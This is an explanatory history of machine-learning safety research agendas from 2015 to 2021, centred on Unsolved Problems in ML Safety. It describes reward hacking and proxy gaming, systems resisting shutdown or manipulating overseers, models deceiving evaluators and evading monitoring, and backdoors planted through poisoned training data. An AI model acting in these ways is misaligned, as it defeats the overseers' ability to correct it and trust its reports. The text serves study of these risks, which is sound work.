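# Machine-learning safety as an academic research agenda, 2020–2022

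## What did AI safety mean before large language models?

AI safety is research that seeks to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2022, a group of researchers, many of them at universities, tried to turn the field's worries about advanced systems into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn to do tasks from data instead of following rules that people wrote. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this programme. It defines ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are events that are rare but severe. The paper divides ML safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

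### A name with no agreed boundary

Around 2020, people used "AI safety" to mean different things. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric survey (a study that counts publications), covers eleven areas, including AI ethics, AI policy, fairness, privacy, reward hacking and value alignment. Researchers who feared catastrophe often meant something much narrower. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) proposed using "AI safety" for getting systems to avoid risks of any size, including a self-driving car crash, and "AI existential safety" for preventing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

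An existential risk is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, retells the standard example, which comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a vastly capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

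AI ethics focused on systems already in use. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists its concerns as bias and social justice, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the energy used in training, and treats the difference from AI safety as mostly one of emphasis. Writers commonly called the ethical issues near-term and the existential ones long-term, which fit a time when a leading 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. Outsiders could miss the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, and that he had since discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considers the remark exaggerated but not baseless.

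Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people on the same side. However, they sorted papers and authors by keywords, and the same data also show overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. The dispute over what "AI safety" means also continued after 2022. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad meaning, in which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, against the habit of reserving the name for catastrophic risks from future systems.

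### Agents, rewards and stop signs

Research on existential risk from AI developed largely outside machine-learning departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such a system, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both pictured advanced AI as a rational agent that chooses the actions that maximise the expected value of some goal.

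*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning as a dominant focus of AI safety over the preceding decade. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Programs learned to play most Atari video games at a human level this way. The reward is usually a stand-in for what people want, and a program can sometimes increase it without doing what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. This is a small-scale example of misalignment, in which a system's objective or behaviour does not fit what its designers intended.

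Researchers could study other safety problems without a theory of agents. One was distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A driving system trained on photographs of roadside stop signs may encounter one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and should ignore it in both cases.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew talent and money to questions about existential risk. At about the same time, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gave researchers real systems to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was an early attempt to put safety concerns in terms that machine-learning researchers would recognise. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI safety had historically been marginal in AI research.

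### How a language model learns, and what GPT-3 changed

A language model learns to assign probabilities to words through pretraining on a large body of ordinary text. The training procedure hides a word, the model gives each candidate word a probability, and the procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers in its network) to make the true word more likely. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, could be trained on gaps in the middle of a sentence, as in "I like ___ sprouts". Models in OpenAI's GPT series always predict the next word. Pretraining a GPT model means searching for the parameters θ that minimize the average of −log p_θ(next word | preceding words) over the training text. This requires no hand labeling, so the text can run to billions of words.

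After pretraining, researchers usually fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. This changed the parameters and produced a model for that one task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried a method that needed fewer examples and left the parameters unchanged. They put the task into the model's input, usually as 10 to 100 solved examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unsolved case for the model to complete. They called this the few-shot setting. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only an instruction.

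GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and at that size prompting often worked. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score was competitive with those of fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Prompting had not made fine-tuning obsolete either. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, and found that prompted GPT-3 did worse on its ordinary test questions than much smaller models they had fine-tuned.

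For researchers choosing a safety problem, GPT-3's scores mattered less than its range of abilities and the fact that it was open to experiment. Earlier models mostly did one job each, and the general systems that worried Bostrom did not exist. GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and essay-writing. Bommasani and colleagues observed that by 2021 almost all the leading language systems were adapted from a handful of pretrained models. A flaw in one of these could reappear in everything developers built on it, so a study of one model could bear on many products.

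GPT-3 also had abilities that its designers had not planned. Hendrycks and colleagues point to arithmetic, which emerged in the larger versions although nobody had explicitly trained them to do it. They contrast this with early models for reading handwritten digits, whose limits were obvious because they could do little else. Finding out what a model can do thus became a research problem of its own, and a difficult one, because a model may fail a test only because of how the question is written. Bommasani and colleagues give the example that GPT-3 got much better at addition once users put commas in the numbers, which shows how hard it is to conclude that a model cannot do a task.

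Language models made testing easier to start, because a researcher could write a sentence instead of setting up the simulated world and reward needed to study a reinforcement-learning agent. The ETHICS benchmark, for example, could use everyday language to test whether a model classifies keeping a penny found on the street as usually acceptable and taking the cash from a lost wallet as wrong. Misalignment also took a form that anyone could observe. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word of every document, true or false, whereas its users may want only true and helpful answers.

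### Conferences and benchmarks

Academic machine-learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, and the main general ones are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Anonymous reviewers judge submissions, and the organisers publish the accepted papers. Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, usually attached to a conference, where researchers can present early work and attract interest in new topics. Safety was a small part of this research. Of the 102,329 papers published by the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined, 6,442, or about 6%, were on safety or ethics.

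Much of the field's work relies on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets or tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare methods. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of labelled photographs, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly. A typical result is a method that beats earlier methods on a benchmark, or a new benchmark on which current methods do badly. Benchmarks appealed to safety researchers because strangers could divide a large problem among themselves and still see whether anyone had made progress. Researchers already knew that the scores could mislead. Brown and colleagues warned that a model can reach a nominally human score by exploiting accidental patterns in narrow training data, and that the score may then exaggerate its real ability.

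### Forums and institutes

The conceptual alignment community consists of researchers, often outside universities, who study future and highly capable AI mainly through argument and theory. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), which announced MIRI's website for technical discussion, gave the site's subject as "value alignment", or how to ensure that machines pursue the goals their developers intend rather than a proxy for them. In 2018, the team behind the discussion site LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum as a successor to MIRI's site. They had considered the academic model and thought an online forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review than a conference or journal. After about three years, several hundred researchers had contributed some 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Alignment researchers have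 since turned to journals as well, with *An Alignment Journal* announcing one that has philanthropic funding and an editorial board.

In this community a result could be a sharper definition of a problem or an argument that a whole class of designs would fail. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, for instance, analysed a goal-seeking system with an off switch. The system will resist the switch if it assigns too little value to being off, and will get its overseers to press it if it assigns too much. Giving equal value to being on and being off does not help either, because the system then has reason to gamble and force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. The argument needs no experiment, and in 2015 there was no suitable system to run one on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) asks what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser. It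 appeared both as a paper and as a series of forum posts, and MIRI described it as a core resource on the alignment problem.

Researchers reviewed one another's arguments publicly, in comments on posts. In a November 2020 post, Critch argued that research on distribution shift would do little for existential safety, since companies would respond by releasing their products sooner. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so better methods should make the released systems somewhat more reliable. Critch answered that reliability is the main factor in the decision to release, so progress mostly leads to earlier releases. Nobody had data to settle the question, though a conference reviewer might well have asked for some. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) conceded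 that much of the thinking on existential risk from AI was still informal and non-technical.

Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, called the two outlooks "Engineering" and "Philosophy". The Engineering camp starts from failures in existing systems and expects some of them to get worse, while the Philosophy camp starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems and takes thought experiments seriously. Both camps accept that distribution shift matters but have different cases in mind. The Philosophy camp tends to regard a self-driving car's mistakes as temporary because more data will fix them, and worries about situations for which people could not supply data even in principle. Steinhardt estimated that the median machine-learning researcher had almost no sympathy for Philosophy, while committed members of the Philosophy camp thought most engineering work irrelevant to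 long-term safety at best. Steinhardt started on the engineering side but came to think that each camp underrated the other's evidence.

### People in both camps, and who paid

Academic machine-learning research and the Alignment Forum's community overlapped. Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote both the ETHICS paper and the 2021 roadmap, and published the essay on the two outlooks on the Alignment Forum. Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), was also a co-author of the ETHICS paper. According to CHAI's announcement (2020), the report Critch wrote with David Krueger relates twenty-nine research directions to existential risk. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research, in 2018 while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and later moved to DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of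 both the ETHICS paper and the roadmap, had gone into AI to reduce existential risk, and chose to work on deep learning when most safety researchers were concentrating on reinforcement learning. The forum's readers did not object to experiments in principle. In a poll of 34 people invited to the Alignment Forum's trial version, interest in new theoretical work averaged 4.4 out of 5 and interest in new machine-learning work averaged 4.2.

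Both government and philanthropic money supported this research. Hendrycks held graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a United States government agency, and Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker; the acknowledgements in the 2021 roadmap and the ETHICS paper name both. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, paid for the ETHICS dataset, and a larger NSF award also supported that research. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so they don't show how much of the work depended on each funder. The philanthropic interest owed much to effective altruism, a movement that, in Roytburg and Miller's account, treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. The co-authors also included company researchers: Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI on the roadmap, and Jerry Li of Microsoft on the ETHICS paper.

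## How did lists of safety problems change from 2016 to 2021?

The 2021 roadmap was one of several research agendas, documents that list open problems and suggest how to start on them. MIRI published one on superintelligent systems in 2014, and broader ones soon followed. Each agenda's contents depended largely on the kind of AI its authors had in mind.

### From proofs to a cleaning robot

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, proposed research in economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Their article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. In the short term, they were concerned with self-driving cars, trading systems and autonomous weapons, and in the long term with systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They named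 four technical problems: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that a system that meets those requirements doesn't behave badly anyway), security against manipulation, and control (people's ability to correct a system once it is running).

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) described verification as proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even with a correct proof, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ leaves out something people care about. Much of what later agendas called distribution shift is the first kind of failure, while reward hacking and side effects are the second.

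*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers a much narrower subject: accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example.

The designers may give the robot the wrong objective. It may then knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect), or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Or the designers may have a good way of judging the robot's work that is impractical to use often. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the learning may go wrong.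 A robot trying out ways to mop should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distribution shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed possible remedies for each problem and proposed experiments. One way to discourage side effects is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, for example by the distance d(s_t, s_0) between the room's present state and its initial state. However, a robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The paper suggested starting with a simulated room full of vases, in a new arrangement each time, to test whether an agent learns to avoid them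 without instruction. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised the paper for its distance from the ways real systems fail.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, all at MIRI, started from much more powerful systems. In a set of workshop slides, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), they said their goal was to know how to train smarter-than-human AI for large, useful tasks, and they assumed that such AI might resemble the machine learning of the day. Some of their eight research areas overlap with the cleaning robot's five problems. For example, impact measures are a way to limit side effects, and informed oversight means training a system to act in ways that help its overseer judge it. Other areas have no counterpart there, such as mild optimisation (pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes) and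 removing a system's incentives to resist shutdown or gather resources.

### Learned rewards at DeepMind

Researchers at DeepMind turned several of these problems into tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built small simulated worlds laid out as grids of squares and ran two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in them. Both algorithms learned to earn the reward they could observe but failed on specification problems, where that reward leaves out part of what the designers want. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any means of dealing with such problems. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification (stating what a system should do), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Specification and robustness correspond roughly to the ψ and φ failures, and assurance is close to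 what the 2021 roadmap calls monitoring.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues looked for a single solution to all the specification problems. They considered one reinforcement-learning agent working for one user, who cannot write down a reward function but can recognise good results. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A separate reward model learns from this feedback what the user wants, and it supplies the agent's reward.

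For tasks that are too hard for the user to judge alone, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed repeating the process, so that an agent A_(k−1), which has already learned an easier task, helps the user evaluate the next agent, A_k. For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel could get help from assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The paper listed five difficulties. The user may not be able to give enough feedback, or the feedback may not cover the situations the agent later meets. The agent may hack the reward, do something unacceptable before anyone can correct it, or fail to pursue even a correct reward. The paper set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow.

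### More than one person, more than one machine

In their 2020 report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Only Russell and colleagues had come close to discussing AI that serves several people at once. Critch and Krueger focused on "prepotent" AI rather than Bostrom's superintelligent agent. Prepotent AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. Such a system need not be generally more intelligent than people. It might only copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene, as a virus can kill a more intelligent animal.

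Critch and Krueger arranged their twenty-nine research directions by the number of people giving instructions and the number of AI systems receiving them. Most alignment research begins with one person and one system. They argued that once one person can hand a task to one system, others will copy the arrangement, and many systems will then interact. Their final direction concerns roles in which people have no incentive to replace a human with a machine. They introduced it with the example of a business owner, Alice, who pays a firm to lay out her blog, then to choose the headlines, and finally to write the posts, because her competitors do the same and rank higher in search results.

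*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) also dealt with interaction, but its subject was cooperation in general. It called alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine that works for that person, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, among parties whose preferences all count. Cooperation requires parties to understand one another, communicate, make credible commitments and build institutions. For example, a self-driving car may let another into its lane only if the other can commit to moving on. Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had neglected such situations in favour of pure contests like chess. By their rough keyword count, about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

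### Reward hacking, from dirt to human approval

The same problem could look quite different from one agenda to the next. Russell and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by dumping out its container and picking up the same dirt again. The fault is just a badly written requirement, and the designer can fix it by asking for a clean floor instead.

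The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* can only observe the floor through its sensors. If it earns reward when it sees no mess, it can close its eyes, cover the mess, or hide from people who might tell it about more. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking and traced it to six general causes. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that normally tracks success stops doing so once a system strongly optimizes for it. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought fully solving the problem would be very difficult. Their partial remedies included tripwires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that alert the developers if exploited.

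By 2018 there was experimental evidence that agents could exploit rewards learned from people. Leike and colleagues reproduced a result on Atari games from an earlier study by Ibarz and others. The experimenters trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward predicted by the model rose while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. Users can correct such loopholes as the agent finds them if they keep giving feedback during training. Leike and colleagues also argued briefly that a suitable reward function exists in principle. If there is at least one history in which the agent behaves acceptably, a reward given only for such histories makes acceptable behaviour optimal. Learning such a function from limited feedback is still difficult in practice, and they considered reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

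Hendrycks and colleagues called the problem "proxy gaming" in 2021 and paid particular attention to human approval as the proxy, which an agent can win by deceiving the people who judge it. They drew their remedies from other parts of the roadmap. An agent that maximises a learned objective will look for errors in it, much as an attacker would, so they wanted researchers to make learned objectives robust to attack. They also hoped that anomaly detectors could catch deceptive behaviour. Amodei and colleagues had raised similar concerns in 2016, warning that learned rewards might be vulnerable to adversarial inputs and that an agent might coerce a person who controls its reward. By 2021, however, the focus had moved from the design of reward functions to the reliability of human judgement.

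### What stayed, what faded and what was new

In the table below, "main" marks a main topic of the agenda, "minor" marks a subject covered under another topic, and a dash marks a subject that was not among the agenda's topics.

| Problem | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues, 2020 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 |
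|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | minor | main | minor | main | – | – | main |
| Side effects | minor | main | main | minor | – | – | main |
| Distribution shift | minor | main | minor | main | minor | – | main |
| Limited human oversight | minor | main | main | main | minor | – | minor |
| Safe exploration | – | main | – | minor | – | – | minor |
| Formal verification | main | minor | – | minor | main | – | minor |
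| Shutdown and correction | main | minor | main | minor | main | – | minor |
| Attacks on AI systems | main | minor | – | minor | main | – | main |
| AI serving several people | minor | – | – | – | main | main | minor |
| Institutions and society | main | – | – | – | main | main | main |
| AI for cyber-defence | minor | – | – | – | minor | – | main |
| Unplanned abilities of pretrained models | – | – | – | – | – | – | main |

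Safe exploration most clearly lost prominence. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. Two years later Leike and colleagues treated it as part of avoiding unacceptable outcomes, since an agent has to learn about dangerous states without visiting them. The 2021 roadmap has no heading for it, and the closest item is a suggestion to teach systems to obey constraints and act cautiously. Researchers continued this kind of work, though. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) dealt with reinforcement learning and cited a recent benchmark for safe exploration. Formal verification and shutdown were also much less prominent in the roadmap than in the 2015 article.

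Hendrycks and colleagues presented two subjects as new, but only the emergent abilities of pretrained models were new to these lists. The other subject, risks in the setting where people use AI, was new compared with the narrower agendas of 2016 and 2018, but Russell and colleagues had already written about law and institutions, and had suggested using machine learning to detect intruders, analyse malware and find flaws in code. Later writers still associated the wider scope with the roadmap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the roadmap's scope with that of *Concrete Problems*, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts the roadmap's four areas as approaches to making AI safe and secure.

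### Why the lists changed

The lists changed partly because the technology changed. Amodei and colleagues gave the promise of reinforcement learning as their first reason for studying accidents, and some of their problems, such as safe exploration, make sense only for agents that act. Pretrained language models, which dominated by 2021, learn from existing text, so they do not explore. However, they can develop abilities that nobody planned, and because their training text comes from the web, strangers can plant hidden behaviour in them by posting poisoned examples.

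The move to pretrained models explains the roadmap's additions better than its omissions. Safe exploration had already stopped being a separate item in 2018, two years before GPT-3. Side effects were still a separate item in 2021, although, like safe exploration, they are mainly a problem for agents. Hendrycks and colleagues still expected future systems to become more agent-like. Interest in institutions had also revived in 2020 for reasons unrelated to language models, as ARCHES and the work on cooperation show.

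Shared authors help to explain the continuity. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six authors on *Concrete Problems*, were also two of the four on the roadmap, which kept robustness and much of the earlier material on objectives. The roadmap's additions match the specialities of its other two authors, as Hendrycks had published on anomaly detection and Carlini on attacks and poisoned training data. Still, the same people could write very different lists. Critch had co-written MIRI's 2016 agenda and Krueger the 2018 paper on reward modelling, yet in 2020 they pointed out that neither document dealt directly with AI serving several people.

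Amodei and colleagues already wanted to reach academics in 2016, so that aim alone cannot explain a later change. They avoided talk of superintelligence because they thought it led to speculative and imprecise discussion, and they chose problems "ready for experimentation today". Critch and Krueger wrote for researchers already interested in existential safety and organised their report around human extinction. They suspected that science fiction and sensational press coverage had put some academics off the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical machine-learning researchers, and illustrated their hazards with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the stock-market Flash Crash of 2010.

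The audience seems to have affected how the new topics were framed more than which topics were chosen. To address bad decisions by political leaders, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed forecasting systems that researchers could test on historical events by giving the model only data from before each event.

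## What were robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published in September 2021, emphasized long-term and long-tail risks. Because almost any research on reliability could fit that emphasis, Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on cases where they expected more capable models to be less safe, and on problems likely to get harder within the decade. They sorted these into four areas. Robustness helps a system withstand hazards (anything with the potential to cause harm), and monitoring helps people notice them. Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues. Systemic safety uses machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, for example by defending the computers it runs on.

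### Why start early?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued against leaving safety until dangerous systems exist. They cited a 1984 report for the Department of Defense in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, writing about aircraft, estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Nobody has a comparable figure for machine learning. Unsafe early choices become hard to undo. The internet, for instance, began as an academic tool designed without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that.

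Finding the faults in safety methods also takes time. In the nineteenth century, a peer-reviewed proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for years before anyone noticed its flaw.

Older engineering methods are a poor fit for machine learning. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions in separate modules, so they can often trace an error to one part and patch it. A neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that people can't easily interpret, and testing it on some cases tells engineers little about the rest. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware similarly failed to carry over to software when software was new.

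The remaining reason was competition. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and pressured inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Strict regulation usually comes only after such a disaster, and even then lobbying or fear of foreign competitors can delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that a larger research community would make safe designs cheaper, so that companies would have less reason to take shortcuts and regulators could demand more. Critch's worry that safer methods mostly lead to earlier releases applies here too.

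### Robustness

The paper divides robustness into black swans and adversaries. Black swans are extreme events that past experience gives little reason to expect. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, then reacted to one another, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. More data did not seem to be enough to solve the problem, because driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed in unusual conditions. Matching human robustness would not be enough either, given how badly institutions coped with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

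Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to spend less effort on mild distribution shifts, which lower a model's accuracy a little, and more on "wild" ones that lower it a lot. They also wanted tests for competent errors, in which a system acts capably but does the wrong thing. These errors can do more damage than a system that stops working. For example, a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card might book one to the wrong city.

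Most research on adversaries studied a narrow problem. An attacker takes an image x that a classifier f labels correctly and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The size of the change, ‖δ‖_p, must stay below a small limit ε, so that a person would barely see it. The limit makes the problem mathematically clean, but real attackers have no reason to respect it. Malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector, and someone posting a copyrighted picture can rotate it to evade detection.

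Hendrycks and colleagues asked for defences against visible attacks and against kinds of attack new to the defender. They also thought researchers had overlooked some of the defender's advantages. An attacker who can only send queries to a model knows less than one who has its parameters, and a car with several cameras can check whether their images agree.

### Monitoring

Hendrycks and colleagues thought organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers might one day operate powerful models. Such organisations depend on early warnings, which an anomaly detector can provide. It scores each input by how different it looks from the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the detector can switch the system to a cautious fallback and alert a person. A lower threshold catches more hazards but sets off more false alarms, and operators who hear too many stop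 paying attention. The detectors of 2021 were far from reliable enough for such organisations. Those for large images could not reliably flag even random noise unless they had seen it in training.

An operator also needs to know how far to trust an answer to an ordinary input. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or P(correct | confidence c) = c. When a calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Models were often overconfident, and they were hardest to calibrate on data unlike their training data, where operators most need calibration.

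Language models can also mislead in their written answers. They made up fluent explanations, gave different ones when asked again, and sometimes gave a worse answer than they could have. Hendrycks and colleagues counted a model as honest if it asserts only what it believes, so an honest model can still be wrong. They suggested looking for contradictions, reasoning that a model that contradicts itself must have asserted something it does not believe. Contradictions are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they implied, because people also hold inconsistent beliefs without lying.

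The rest of monitoring concerns functions hidden inside a model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden function that an attacker plants. For example, an attacker could tamper with the training of a face-recognition system so that it lets anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery into a building. The system works normally for everybody else, so ordinary testing will not reveal the fault. A few poisoned images posted online may be enough to plant a trojan. The paper proposed contests in which some researchers plant trojans and others look for them, partly because it is easier to check a detector's sensitivity when somebody knows which trojans are there.

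Other hidden functions arise without an attacker. After the release of one model that links images with text, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made its pictures much better. Users could discover dangerous abilities in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a growing set of tests for hazardous abilities, such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods on any subject. They also wanted ways to remove such abilities from models, but noted that an ability might only appear to be gone.

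### Alignment

The alignment section starts with the problem that a system that does exactly what its owner wants may still do harm if the owner is, for example, a cigarette company lying to its customers. The paper then sets this problem aside and turns to technical problems that would remain even if everyone chose good goals.

The designers of a system that recommends videos can easily measure clicks and viewing time, but these measures leave out whether people are better off for watching. Value learning is the attempt to replace such measures with models of things people care about, including wellbeing and fairness. The ETHICS dataset was an early attempt to test such models.

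Even a good measure of wellbeing would be hard to act on. Something a viewer enjoys tonight may leave them worse off next year. The system therefore has to plan over long periods, and its designers have to wait a long time to find out whether it works. Hendrycks and colleagues called this problem translating values into action. They pointed out that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it. They also warned that when a system divides a goal among its parts, the parts may prioritize their smaller goals over the original one.

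Proxy gaming can defeat a measure that looked sensible. In a well-known story, a governor of Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Hendrycks and colleagues treated unintended consequences separately, as cases where the outcome is one that neither the person setting the goal nor the system pursuing it was aiming for. Their example is online platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and got many users addicted. The distinction isn't sharp, since this example could equally be called a failed proxy.

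Value clarification deals with unsettled questions about people's goals, such as what a society should do if many of its members spend most of their time talking to chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI could eventually help with such questions, and suggested starting with a system that scores highly in the philosophy olympiad, a contest for school students. A high score would show skill in argument, but it's much less clear what would show that a system had improved anyone's values.

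### Systemic safety

A well-aligned model is still unsafe if an intruder can take control of it. Systemic safety therefore includes machine learning for cyberdefence. A model might learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when the program starts sending data it should not. Later models might write security patches as well as find flaws. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of automated cyberattacks speculative, but expected hacking to require much less skill if people could fine-tune models for it. They wanted researchers to choose clearly defensive work, because attackers may also be able to use tools that find flaws.

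The other topic was using machine learning to help institutions make better decisions. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to catastrophe several times. A forecasting model could give leaders probabilities for events over the coming months, and an advisory system could point out similar past crises or options they had missed. The paper called this approach speculative and warned that leaders might rely too much on a good forecaster, or take greater risks because they had one.

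### Layers with holes in them

Hendrycks and colleagues used a Swiss cheese model to illustrate why researchers should work on all four areas. In the model, each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and a hazard does harm only if it gets through every slice. For example, a system with good goals may still misread an event unlike anything in its training, but an operator may notice in time to stop the system.

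The benefit of extra layers depends on how independently they fail. Suppose each of four layers misses one hazard in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that a hazard gets through all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if one hazard in a hundred has a feature that defeats every layer, the chance is at least 1 in 100, no matter how well the layers work against everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave no such probabilities and called their picture highly simplified. They also described the four problems as interdependent and gave this as a reason to work on them together. Better anomaly detection, for instance, would help against both proxy gaming and cyberattacks. But if one kind of detector protects against several hazards, its failure exposes people to all of them. A model that deceives people to win their approval is particularly difficult to handle, because its faulty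 goals also give it an incentive to evade monitoring.

### New names and a second audience

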